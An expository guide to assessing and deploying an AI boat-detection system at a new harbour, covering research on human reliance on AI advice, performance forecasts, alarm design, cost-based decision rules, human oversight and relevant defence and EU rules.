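It is hard to say which group a skipper resembles, because a skipper with 20 years in the harbour is an expert on boats but a beginner with the detector. That experience should help when a canoe is in plain sight, but it gives no basis for judging whether the detector can detect a canoe in haze.

### Noticing that the advice has got worse

A system may work well for months and then start to fail, for instance when the fishing season brings out more canoes. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) tested whether people notice such a decline, with 61 participants in a laboratory at Paderborn University and 70 online. Participants either sorted abstract shapes into two types or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. They worked alone in one session and in a later session received advice they believed came from an AI.

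The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 pictures. Its accuracy fell to 75%, 60% and then 45% over the next three blocks of 24 pictures, and returned to 90% for the last 72. The researchers asked people about their trust after every 48 pictures. After the 45% block, people reported slightly less trust and slightly more distrust than in the two earlier surveys, the second of which came just after the 75% block. So they had noticed something by the time the advice was worse than a coin toss, but it is doubtful that they noticed the first drop.

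People did worse when the advice got worse, even though they noticed the change. Their ability to tell the two categories apart, measured by a statistic called d′ that is 0 for someone who is guessing, fell from 2.0 to about 1.35. For someone who doesn't favour either answer, that is a fall from about 84% correct to about 75%. When the advice recovered, the score returned to its earlier level but didn't rise above it, so seeing the errors hadn't made people better at rejecting wrong advice. An instruction at the start to remain sceptical made no clear difference.

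A decline on the launch would be much harder to spot than the bad advice was for the volunteers, who saw each piece of it next to the picture that contradicted it. A rise in the miss rate from 0.95% to 2.3%, as in the rowing-boat example, means one extra miss in about 74 vessels, and a skipper who doesn't happen to see the missed boat won't know about it.

When people seldom learn whether a system was right, they look for other clues. In three experiments reported in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin found that people's reliance on a model depended on how often it agreed with them on cases where they felt confident. The skipper feels confident about a motorboat on a clear afternoon, and the system will nearly always agree. A month of such agreement would build the skipper's trust without showing how well the system handles canoes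 or haze.

People also tend to stop looking for mistakes when a system agrees with them. In the skin cancer experiment, when the AI agreed with a person's first answer, the person changed it in only 6 of 375 cases, and their confidence rose by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. If the skipper sees no boat and the system shows none, the skipper will probably feel surer that the water is clear, although haze may have hidden the same canoe from both.

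### From volunteers to a working crew

We found no field study of working operators using an OOD detector, though one may exist. The nearest evidence from live use concerns warnings about a chatbot's answers. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), participants said they checked consequential or questionable claims more often, but most interactions continued without an explicit response to the warning, and direct scrutiny of the answers didn't increase significantly. As with the interactive explanations, people's opinion of the warnings was better than their measured effect. People rated about 80% of the warnings about overconfidence as helpful, and about 70% of those about possible false statements.

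Experiments on short tasks also contain far more errors than a crew would see. The animal classifier was wrong a third of the time and the puzzle adviser half the time, while the launch's system should miss no more than one vessel in 100. Volunteers who find five errors in 18 seconds have a reason to keep looking, but a skipper may go weeks without seeing a miss. The main part of the animal experiment lasted only 90 seconds, so it can't show how attention changes over a season.

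The stakes also differ, and it isn't obvious which way this matters. A few cents may be too little to make volunteers careful. But in the skin cancer experiment, where the stakes were imaginary, people still leaned heavily towards caution and initially called 59% of the marks cancerous, although they knew cancer was much rarer. A skipper who fears running down a canoe may likewise slow for every warning at first, but after a month of false alarms, the inconvenience of slowing down will be more vivid to them than the risk of hitting a canoe.

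Wrong advice made people less accurate than they were alone. This finding is the most likely to carry over, since it appeared in very different tasks with Paderborn's volunteers, the hospital clinicians and the radiologists. The benefit of warnings is less certain because the clearest gains came from signals that matched the errors perfectly. The percentages from these studies shouldn't go into a safety case for the launch.

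An owner can measure some of this on board. After the silent trial, the skipper can use the system for a few weeks with a lookout still on deck. The lookout notes whether the skipper looked up after each warning, and which boats the skipper overlooked when the system gave no warning. If the skipper checks 50 warnings in the first week but only 20 of about 50 in the fourth, the warnings are losing their effect, even if the detector works as before.

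## What helps operators judge better

A skipper who has stopped checking warnings might need better information before each trip, more training or fewer false alarms. Researchers have tested a version of each. The system can forecast its own performance, the owner can brief the skipper and arrange practice, and the developer can change when and how the alarm comes on. Forecasts have worked best so far, although most of the evidence comes from simulated robots.

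### Forecasting performance by simulation

Software produces a forecast by running a model of the task many times before the real attempt and comparing the results with a standard that the operator has set. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) includes this in a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. Its five factors are how well the system has interpreted the user's intentions, how well its model fits the world, how good its planning is, how its expected results compare with the standard, and how it did on similar tasks before. The paper gives detailed methods only for planning quality and expected results.

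The score for expected results is called outcome assessment. Let U be the average amount by which the runs beat the standard, counting a run that falls short as zero, and let L be the average shortfall, counting a run that meets the standard as zero. In its basic form,

score = (U − L) / (U + L),

which goes from −1 (every run falls short) to 1 (every run beats the standard). If a task has an even chance of gaining 25 points or losing 5, and the standard is to break even, U is 12.5, L is 2.5 and the score is 2/3.

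Suppose the skipper wants a warning by the time a boat is 300 metres away. In 100 simulated approaches, the launch's system gives 70 warnings at 400 metres and 30 at 100 metres. U is then 70 metres, L is 60 metres and the score is 10/130, or about 0.08. A simpler version counts only passes and failures, which gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The first score is lower because the late warnings come 200 metres too late, while the others come only 100 metres early.

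A single score can hide the risk of a rare disaster. A 99% chance of gaining 10 points with a 1% chance of losing 330 gets the same score, 0.5, as an even chance of gaining 15 or losing 5. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this kind of ambiguity and suggest variants of the formula that can distinguish such cases. A skipper can ask for the worst simulated result along with the score.

### An experiment with 155 drivers

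Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested whether such forecasts help people who aren't robotics experts. They recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid. The map showed only the robot's surroundings and the places it had already explored. Debris could push the robot off course when it drove itself, and falling into a crater ended the task. Participants could let the robot drive, take the controls or abandon the task at any time.

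Before each task, the software ran 100 simulations and turned the score into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good" confidence in reaching the goal. On this scale, the launch's 0.08 would be "fair" and its 0.4 would be "good". Some participants saw these labels, others saw random labels, and everyone also did some tasks with no label.

Participants failed significantly fewer tasks with real forecasts than with none. The effect size was 0.22, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). Having a robot that drove well, rather than one that often moved at random, had a larger effect (0.35).

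People also abandoned more tasks when they had a forecast, so they may have avoided some failures by giving up. Giving up could still be sensible. A participant started each task with five points and lost all five for failing, three for abandoning it and a tenth of a point for each move made by hand. For someone choosing only between abandoning the task and leaving the robot to drive, abandoning scored better on average when the robot's chance of success was below 40%. An owner should likewise decide how bad a cancelled trip is compared with an accident, because a pessimistic forecast will lead to more cancellations.

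The forecasts led participants to take over more of the driving after "bad" or "very bad" labels than after "good" or "very good" ones. Conlon and colleagues measured this by subtracting the participant's moves from the robot's and dividing by the total, so 30 moves by the robot and 10 by the participant gave 0.5, and a lower figure meant that the participant drove more. But participants tended to follow the label whether or not it was accurate. Their stated trust in the robot rose only slightly with real forecasts, and the rise could have been due to chance.

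A second paper, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (2022), may not be a separate confirmation, because a summary on Conlon's website, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists both papers under the same study of 155 people.

Israelsen and colleagues describe a separate experiment in which 255 people approved or cancelled trips by a simulated delivery vehicle that had to avoid capture. The penalty was heavy for approving a trip that ended in capture and light for cancelling one. People who saw scores for both planning quality and expected results completed more deliveries on average than the other groups. The task is close to the owner's decision about whether the launch should go out, except that participants could see a bad decision fail within minutes, which an owner often can't.

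### Renewing a forecast during the task

A forecast made at the berth may be out of date by the time the launch reaches the breakwater. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes software that issues a new forecast when events stop matching its predictions. The software saves the predictions from its first simulations and compares each new observation with them using the surprise index, which is roughly the probability, according to the model, of something at least as unusual as what happened. If the index falls below a chosen threshold, the software reruns the simulations from the current position and reports the new forecast.

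For example, suppose the model expects the launch to travel at 6 knots, with a standard deviation of half a knot, and it is travelling at 5. If speeds follow a bell curve, the surprise index is about 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, the software would simulate the rest of the trip again. A higher threshold catches more changes but needs more computing. The software checks several measurements and uses the most surprising one, so it can detect an abnormal position even when the speed is normal. It can also find that conditions are better than expected, and the operator could then let the system do more.

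The researchers tested the method on simulated and real robots, but only a small demonstration had a person supervising. Their results are therefore good evidence that software can detect a stale forecast, but not that people make better decisions when the forecast is renewed.

It also doesn't catch missed detections, which matters in Port B. If the launch's system doesn't detect a canoe, it predicts open water and then records open water, so nothing triggers a new forecast.

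### Checking a program's assumptions while it runs

Software can also check the assumptions behind a robot's programs directly. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to do this. The designer first lists the assumptions and writes a small checker for each, along with checkers that measure progress on the task. As the robot works, the software records how well each assumption holds. It then uses records of earlier runs to estimate how far the robot's performance will depart from normal, and compares the estimate with the required standard.

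On the launch, one checker could test whether the horizon appears where it should for a camera at the right height. Another could test whether pictures arrive often enough, and a third whether the launch is still inside the breakwater. These checkers would automate some of the checks that the skipper made by hand from the table of assumptions, and would catch a camera that slips on its mount halfway through a trip.

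The method accurately predicted the performance of two simulated navigation robots and a real robot that arranged coloured blocks on a table. In some tests, the surroundings or the robot's hardware changed mid-task. The researchers point out that writing checkers takes effort that could have gone into making the robot better at its job.

The estimates can be wrong too. In a follow-up paper, *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich trained a second model to correct the first one's estimates. The corrected estimates were much better at separating successes from failures, even when the original ones were poor at it. But both models learn from earlier runs with known results, and an owner who has just arrived in Port B has no such runs from there. A checker can detect at once that the camera has tilted, but nobody has yet measured how the tilt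 affects canoe detection.

### When the model of the site is wrong

The accuracy of all the simulated forecasts depends on the model of the site. Suppose the developer builds a simulation of Port B from Port A's recordings and leaves out the canoes. The simulation might forecast a miss rate of 0.95%. If canoes are really 4% of the traffic and the system misses half of them, the true rate is about 2.9%. Running the simulation 10,000 times instead of 100 would make the forecast more precise but wouldn't correct the error, because every run would leave out the canoes.

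Israelsen and colleagues accept that the data behind their scores comes largely from the system's own model of the task and may be untrustworthy from the start. Their framework includes a factor for how well the model fits the world, but the statistical test for it needs records of actual trips. They note that a delivery vehicle can't run this test before its first trip on a new road network. The owner most wants a forecast before that first trip, when it is hardest to check.

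After some trips, the owner can compare the forecasts with what happened. The Brier score averages the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the results, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. A lower score is better. If the system forecasts a 90% chance of success for each of ten trips and six succeed, its score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10, or 0.33. Forecasting 60% each time would have scored 0.24. The score measures the accuracy of the forecasts, not how well the system works, so a system that always fails and always forecasts a 0% chance of success scores a perfect 0.

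People tend to follow a forecast even when it is wrong, so a supplier should have to show this record before a crew sees any forecasts. Until such a record exists for Port B, the silent trial is better evidence than any simulation.

### Telling people about a model's limits

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better briefing helps people judge a model. They recruited 418 people in the UK and showed each person a model's predictions for 15 skin marks, some cancerous. The display included a score for how likely the mark was to be cancer, another for how closely the picture resembled the training data, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction.

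Beforehand, participants received one of five briefings. One had no examples. The others had two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, one of each, or one of each plus a demonstration of the model's limits. The demonstration showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction a lot, even though the skin mark was the same.

Only the demonstration of limits clearly changed people's trust in individual predictions, and only compared with the briefing that had no examples. Surprisingly, it raised average trust, from 0.67 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Perhaps people take openness about faults as a sign of quality. Whether the higher trust was better justified depended on which measure of the model's performance the researchers compared it with. An owner therefore shouldn't assume that a frank briefing will make a crew more careful.

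The participants' judgment also did not improve over the 15 cases, but they never learned which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. A skipper who practises on recordings from the silent trial has a better chance of improving, because they can see the system's output and then check it against the lookout's record.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the briefing. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the model's performance, and the briefing explained about 3%. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of experience, because the model's performance also varied between the sets. Someone who rates every prediction at 70% is right about a set in which 70% of the predictions are correct and 20 points off for a set in which 90% are correct, even if they noticed no difference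 between the sets. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

### Practice at finding faults

A more active kind of training gets people to look for the system's mistakes before they rely on it. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) reports a test of this training at Delft University of Technology, in which 234 people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. For each review, participants made their own choice, saw the AI's advice with the words that influenced it highlighted, and then made a final choice. They did this for ten reviews before the training and ten after. The AI was right about 80% of each set.

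In the training, participants worked through eight reviews, corrected the highlighted words and said whether the AI's advice was right. They got feedback after each review. A control group worked through eight ordinary reviews without feedback.

The training didn't help. Among those who had it, average accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, they switched to its answer 28% of the time, down from 34%. They were no better at estimating how often the AI was right. Across the whole experiment, people thought the AI was right about 58% of the time and expected to do better than that themselves. They averaged 64%, but would have scored 80% by always accepting its advice.

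The training cases may explain some of this. The AI was wrong on half of them, compared with a fifth of the ordinary reviews, so the training made it look worse than it was. Switching fell more among people who saw the AI's mistakes first, from 39% to 29%, but the differences between the training orders could have been due to chance.

For the launch, the owner could choose 20 recordings, some in which the system detects canoes and some in which it misses them. The owner should tell the skipper how often each result occurred in the trial. Otherwise, a skipper who sees ten misses in 20 recordings may conclude that the system misses half of all canoes. Starting with a few ordinary recordings would also avoid a bad first impression.

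A simpler habit, committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, may reduce over-reliance. It did so in experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, which Ventura and colleagues cite. The Delft participants also answered first, but they relied on the AI too little, so the habit doesn't always lead to the right amount of reliance. It suits a skipper, who can look over the water before checking the screen and slow down if there is a boat in either view. The skipper will sometimes slow down unnecessarily, but never has to decide which view to trust when only one shows a boat.

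### Acting on an alarm and relaxing without one

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm comes on, from reliance, which in this narrower sense is relaxing when it stays off. A skipper who looks up at every warning but otherwise reads the chart shows a high degree of both.

A system that misses canoes should mainly reduce reliance, because the skipper learns that silence doesn't mean open water. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, but Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found in a 2007 experiment that they reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses seemed to affect only reliance. An aid prone to false alarms also hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses. A likely reason is that a false alarm is obvious, while a miss often goes unnoticed. After a morning of false alarms, a skipper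 may decide that the light is broken and ignore both its warnings and its silence.

Losing reliance on a detector isn't always bad. A skipper who watches the water all the time because the warning light seems useless may be safer than one who assumes the water is clear whenever the light is off, at least until the constant watching becomes tiring. But the owner has then paid for a detector that only distracts the crew. False alarms still don't justify making the detector as quiet as possible, because it would miss more canoes, and a skipper who has come to rely on it won't be looking for them.

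### The 70% rule

Alarm designers often quote a rule that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid. The usual source is Wickens and Dixon's 2007 review of earlier experiments. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* cites that review and a 2003 study by Maltz and Shinar, but puts the threshold at around 75%.

An unreliable aid harms only people who depend on it, but they may keep doing so when they would do better without it. Suppose a skipper working alone judges 90% of boats correctly and hands a third of the decisions to an aid that is right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy falls to about 83%. If the skipper alone were right only 60% of the time, the same aid would raise accuracy to about 63%. How accurate an aid must be to help therefore depends on how good the person is without it, and probably also on how busy they are, since handing over decisions frees attention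 for steering.

Reliability is also a misleading measure for rare events. In the Port A example, the OOD detector responded correctly to 949 of 1,000 vessels, or about 95%. A broken light that never came on would be "right" about the 980 familiar vessels, or 98%. Both pass the 70% test, and the broken light scores higher. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, treat an alarm's reliability and its threshold as separate properties, because the threshold determines whether its errors are mostly misses or mostly false alarms. An owner should therefore ask for both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

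People can make poor use of an aid even when it is highly reliable. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants decided whether a signal was present with help from an aid that scored 3 on the d′ scale. Such an aid is right about 93% of the time when signals are as common as non-signals and it doesn't favour either answer. If a person who scores 2 combined their judgment perfectly with the aid's, and their errors were unrelated, together they would score √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6, which is about 96% right. The actual teams of person and aid came close to the least efficient way of combining judgments that the researchers considered, and were much less efficient than pairs of people. This was mainly because participants used the aid too little.

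### Graded warnings

A graded warning shows how likely it is that something is wrong, for instance with amber for a weak warning and red for a strong one. In Port A, the detector's 67 warnings might divide into 12 red ones, 10 of them right, and 55 amber ones, 8 of them right. The skipper could then slow down at once for red and only look up for amber.

A graded warning seems sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. People underused the aid in the signal detection experiment even though it gave an estimate of its certainty with every answer. The graded labels in the robot experiment did influence who drove. But with real and random labels counted together, the clear differences in control were between the two worst labels and the other three. Participants didn't clearly distinguish "very bad" from "bad", or "fair" from "very good". Two or three levels are therefore probably enough for the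 launch.

Grading also creates a new risk that the skipper will start ignoring amber warnings if most of them are false. The eight unfamiliar boats correctly flagged amber would then pass without a look, in addition to the two that the detector missed. The lookout, who records whether the skipper looks up, should therefore count amber warnings separately.

### What to provide

The supplier is in the best position to provide most of the information:

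- **A forecast with its record.** It should name the standard, the worst simulated result and the types of craft in the simulation, and come with a comparison of past forecasts and results. If there are no canoes in the simulation, the forecast doesn't cover them.
- **A notice when the forecast is out of date.** The supplier should also list which changes can trigger it. A boat that the system fails to detect usually won't.
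- **Separate signals for separate problems.** "Boat ahead", "unfamiliar boat" and "camera fault" call for different actions, so they shouldn't share a light.

The employer has to provide the conditions in which a crew can use it:

- **Practice with the right answers.** The silent trial's recordings are suitable, along with the true frequency of each kind of mistake.
- **A routine of looking at the water first**, and slowing down if either the skipper or the system finds a boat.
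- **A test of the alarms during normal work.** *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) gives a useful pattern. The researchers first ran a robot without human help to find where it got into difficulty. They then had people answer its alerts while also following its route and checking the objects it had detected. A skipper should likewise try the alarms while steering and using the radio.
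- **Someone to report false alarms to**, who can get the developer to change the threshold. Without that, the only remedy on board is to switch the detector off.

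## Deciding whether to use, restrict or withhold the system

By this stage the owner of the launch has a list of assumptions, a record of how Port B compares with the stated conditions, a log from the silent trial and perhaps a count of the detector's warnings. The owner can use the system as the safety case describes, use it with limits, gather more evidence first, or not use it.

"Use" here means relying on the system, for instance by sending the lookout home or going faster because the screen shows no boats. A crew that switches the system on but works exactly as before isn't relying on it.

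### Results that support each decision

| Decision | Comparison with the ODD | Silent trial | OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use as assured | Every condition inside, and nothing important missing from the list | Passed as planned, with enough cases of each important type | Warns about as often as at the original site |
| Use with limits | Some conditions outside or unknown, but the crew can avoid or cover them | Passed within the limits | Most warnings concern cases that the limits cover |
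| Gather more evidence | Important conditions unknown | Too few cases, or too few of one type | Warns more often, and nobody knows why |
| Do not use | A condition is outside, and nobody can avoid or cover it | More misses than the owner can accept | Makes no difference |

These results will often disagree because they measure different things. The trial counts the system's own errors, so it should outweigh the others wherever it has enough cases. If every condition is inside the ODD but the system misses 10 of 299 vessels, the owner shouldn't rely on it. A system that met the claimed 1% miss rate would miss 10 or more in only about one in 1,000 such trials.

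A successful trial outside the ODD is evidence about Port B, but the safety case still doesn't cover the condition tested. The owner can send the log to the developer, ask for a wider ODD, and rely on the system only within the existing one until the developer replies.

If the detector warned often but the trial went well, the skipper should look up the flagged vessels in the log. They may be unfamiliar boats that the system detected anyway. If the detector seldom warned and the system still missed boats, the detector doesn't respond to whatever caused the misses, and a lack of warnings shouldn't count in the system's favour.

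A cautious owner who requires good results on all three checks will turn down 27% of suitable sites if each check wrongly rejects 10% of them and the checks' mistakes are unrelated. Whether that is too many depends on how bad it is to reject a suitable site compared with accepting an unsuitable one.

### A decision rule with costs

Let p be the chance that the assurance argument holds at the new site. Suppose that relying on the system when the argument fails costs 50 on average over a season, mostly in harm to people in other boats. Withholding it when the argument holds costs 5, mostly in wages and slower trips. Comparing the average costs, as for the detector's threshold, shows that relying on the system is cheaper when

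p > 50 / (50 + 5), or about 91%.

Only the ratio of the two penalties matters, so 500 and 50 would give the same answer. The owner has to decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one wrong decision to rely on the system (here, ten). The harbour master should have a say in this ratio, as with the detector's threshold.

Limits add a third choice. Suppose they cost 1 when the argument holds and reduce the cost of a failed argument from 50 to 10:

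| Decision | Cost if the argument holds | Cost if it fails | Average cost when p is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use as assured | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Use with limits | 1 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Do not use | 5 | 0 | 4 |

With these figures, limited use has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 71% and 98%. If the limits reduced the loss from a failed argument only to 30, that range would shrink to between 88% and 95%. The case for limited use therefore depends mostly on how well the limits work.

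The table also shows the most that further evidence could be worth. At 80%, even a perfect answer would save the owner only 2.8 a season compared with limited use, so a trial that costs more than that would need several seasons to recover its cost. It is usually cheaper to collect evidence while using the system with limits than to keep it switched off until the evidence is complete.

### Putting a number on the chance

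Passing a trial at 95% confidence means that a system at the limit would rarely have passed, not that the claim has a 95% chance of being true. To estimate p, the owner also needs to judge how likely the claim was to be true before the trial.

The system missed none of the 12 canoes in the Port B trial. Suppose the owner had thought it equally likely that the system misses 1% of canoes, as with other boats, or 20%. The chance of no misses among 12 canoes is 89% at the 1% rate and 7% at the 20% rate, so the probability that the 1% rate is correct rises to 0.886 / (0.886 + 0.069), or about 93%. If the owner had considered 10% instead of 20% as the higher rate, the same result would raise that probability to only 76%.

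One answer is above the 91% threshold and the other is below it. The trial doesn't show which starting assumption is right, so the owner can't defend a single number. But both answers lie between 71% and 98%, where limited use has the lowest expected loss, so the owner can choose limited use under either assumption.

In other cases, too, the owner can calculate the expected loss from each decision at the lowest and highest chances that a reasonable person would defend. If the same decision is best at both ends, people don't need to agree on the exact chance. If not, the owner should look for evidence that would narrow the range. For example, 59 canoes with no misses would raise the chance above 99% under either assumption, as long as they weren't the same few canoes every day.

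An owner who has moved similar systems 20 times, and found that the argument held 17 times, could instead start at about 85% confidence. The skipper, the harbour master and the developer can also each write down a figure before hearing the others', and a wide spread is a reason to gather more evidence. Multiplying the skipper's confidence in each assumption tends to give a low figure, such as the earlier 60%.

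Sometimes the honest range is close to 10% to 95%. The owner can then compare the worst outcomes (50 for full use, 10 for limited use and 5 for no use) and leave the system off. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, has a similar rule for cases where the evidence is too weak. It states that imprecise requirements and unpredictable behaviour make some AI hard to assure, and forbids adopting such AI where this presents too much risk.

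### Limits that keep the argument intact

A limit preserves an argument if it makes a doubtful assumption true again and somebody can tell when the crew has broken it. JSP 936 requires measures that bound a system's behaviour so that people can quantify the risks better, and mentions bounds on place, time and function. On the launch, the noon start and the turn at the breakwater already limit time and place. The owner could add two more limits:

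- **Speed.** If a lookout first sees a low canoe at 150 metres, the launch reaches it in 49 seconds at 6 knots and in 19 seconds at 15 knots.
- **Function.** The skipper acts on the system's warnings but never treats its silence as a sign of open water.

If an owner restricts when or where the system is used, the evidence must come from the conditions that are still allowed. Suppose use is restricted to afternoons, and only 209 of the 299 vessels in the trial passed after noon. The upper bound on the afternoon miss rate is then 1.4%, and the trial no longer supports the 1% claim. An owner who chooses a restriction after seeing the misses in order to exclude them, for instance by banning use in the one corner of the harbour where they happened, needs a new trial to show that the restriction works.

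The U.S. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends task-based certification. Testers approve a system for specific tasks in limited operations, withhold approval for tasks where they lack proof, and add tasks as the system matures. The guidebook excludes decision aids that don't physically act, so it wouldn't cover the launch's warning system, but the idea is still useful where an operator can choose the task. A skipper can refuse to sail at dawn but can't arrange to meet only motorboats, so approval for motorboats alone would be useless in Port B.

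### Why a human supervisor may not be enough

The most common restriction is to have a person watch the system. Suppose the system misses 20% of canoes and a lookout misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, only 2% of canoes get past both. But if haze makes the system miss every canoe the lookout misses, 10% get past both, the same as with the lookout alone. The lookout may also do worse with the system than without it, as the radiologists did when they saw wrong results.

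A second observer therefore counts as a limit only if they watch the water instead of the screen, see a canoe early enough for the launch to avoid it, and have the authority to make the skipper stop. Someone also has to measure how many canoes the observer spots while the system is running. A supervisor in an office who sees only the system's output can't correct a missed canoe, because the output doesn't show it.

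Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, proposes that a certifying authority license a system for use within tested limits, and in some situations license only particular combinations of people and machine. Tate compares this with driving, where a car licence doesn't cover motorcycles. On this view, the owner should approve the launch, the system and a trained crew together, and a new lookout would need some practice before the approval applied.

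JSP 936 requires an analysis of how work is divided between people and AI, including what the people contribute to safety. It also calls for training on difficult cases in which the crew must return to working without the system. The skipper could practise this by switching the screen off halfway through a trip.

### The decision at Port B

The owner has changed the launch's hours and route to avoid the haze, the dusk, the ferry and the open water, so the launch now meets the listed conditions. The trial ran within the same limits, and the system missed none of 299 vessels. Canoes aren't on the list, and only 12 came within 500 metres, so the upper limit on their miss rate is about 22%.

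If 120 canoes come that close over a season, the system could miss one of them or as many as 26, based on the trial. Few of those misses would end in a collision with a lookout on deck, but without one, avoiding a collision would depend on the skipper or the fisherman noticing in time. The evidence doesn't justify operating without a lookout.

The evidence does justify using the system with the lookout on deck, at no more than 6 knots, and with the rule about silence. The skipper then gets warnings about the motorboats that make up most of the traffic, and the lookout, who can't see the screen, keeps logging canoes. Another 47 canoes without a miss would bring the total to 59, which would take three to seven weeks if one or two come close each day.

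A single missed canoe wouldn't force the owner to switch the system off, but it would raise the upper limit to about 34% if it happened among the first 12. The lookout would then have to stay for much longer. Any of these findings would justify refusing the system altogether:

- The owner can't pay for a lookout, so nothing else would catch the system's mistakes.
- The skipper overlooks more boats with the system on than with it off.
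- Nobody can enforce the limits, for instance because the skipper earns more by starting before noon.
- The developer learns that the system regularly misses low wooden boats, and the lookout can't see them in time either.

The fishermen might also object. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines a system as assured only once the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in its main claim and have accepted the case for it. People in Port A may have done so, but nobody there could accept the risk on behalf of the fishermen in Port B.

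### Who has the authority to decide

A private owner can settle most of this with the harbour master. In larger organisations, the person at the site usually has more freedom to reject a system than to extend its approved use.

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires a senior review of some systems. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a system before formal development and again before fielding, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Commanders who then authorise its use must take appropriate care and follow the weapon's safety rules and the law of war, as Garamone reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

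The 2023 text may be out of date. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year afterwards, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The update was due by 3 September, so a commander should look for a newer version before relying on this one. The test guidebook is not a substitute because it isn't a directive and doesn't assign responsibilities.

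In Britain, JSP 936 leaves it to "risk owners" to judge whether the evidence is adequate. Before reusing a model, they must know enough about its assumptions, known errors and operational design domain to understand the risk. If the system moves to another organisation, a senior officer there must understand and accept the risk of using it. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a 2026 handbook from the Defence AI Centre that follows the policy, so the policy remains current.

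JSP 936 sets the level of approval by the ethical risk that remains once the limits are working. Approval ranges from an ordinary business process for the lowest risk to the ministry's second most senior official, or exceptionally a minister, for the highest. A team that overstates what its limits achieve can therefore keep the decision at a lower level, so whoever approves the system should ask for evidence about the limits as well as the model.

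Medicine divides the authority differently. A regulator clears a device for a stated use, a hospital decides whether to adopt it, and a doctor decides what to do for each patient. The hospital's decision is closest to the owner's. In aviation, the authority approves the equipment and the airline chooses whether to use it within the approved limits. The captain has the final say on the flight and can turn an approved system off, but can't approve a new use for it.

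### The EU's duties on deployers

The EU's AI Act calls an organisation that uses a system a "deployer". The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what a deployer of a high-risk system must do:

- Follow the instructions for use.
- Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support for it.
- Make sure that input data is relevant and representative, as far as the deployer controls it. (A skipper has little control over which boats sail past.)
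- Tell the provider and the authorities, and suspend use, on finding reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed.
- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. The annotated copy of *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

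Even after those dates, the duties may not apply to a system like the launch's. A component counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the amended rules exclude systems meant solely for user assistance or convenience. A warning about nearby vessels looks like a safety function, but a supplier might describe it as a convenience. Systems already in service come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. Moving a launch to another harbour doesn't change the system's design, so on a plain reading it wouldn't trigger the duties.

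### What to write down

JSP 936 requires senior leaders to keep evidence of their decisions about AI risk. The American guidebook recommends documenting the risk tolerance and the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment, which makes it harder to relax the standard after a bad result. For the launch, one page is enough if it covers the decision, its limits, the evidence, the unknown entries, the decision's expiry date, and who accepted the risk and on whose behalf. The entry for canoes might read "12 seen, none missed, miss rate could be up to 22%, lookout stays until 59 seen". Six months of logs may not be enough where traffic changes with the season, so the owner should keep at least a year's.

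### When refusing the system also costs lives

Suppose a ferry with 60 passengers aboard runs aground in thick haze in Port B, and a launch fitted with the system is about to go to its aid. Visibility is far below the safety case's limit, so the safety case doesn't support using the system. People could die if the launch stays in port, but going without relying on the system might have little downside. If a crew member can keep a lookout while the skipper goes slowly, the launch can sail at once, and nobody has to decide whether the safety case still holds.

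The decision is harder if the lookout has to help passengers aboard, and keeping someone at the bow would slow the rescue. The harm from withholding a system that works might then be 200 instead of 5. The harm from relying on it wrongly may also rise, say to 100, because the launch is full and other small boats have come to help. The threshold falls from 91% to 100/300, or about 33%. If the owner puts the chance that the system works in this haze at 60%, relying on it is right for this trip but wrong for the next routine one. The emergency is no reason to change the 60%, because it provides no evidence about how the system performs in haze.

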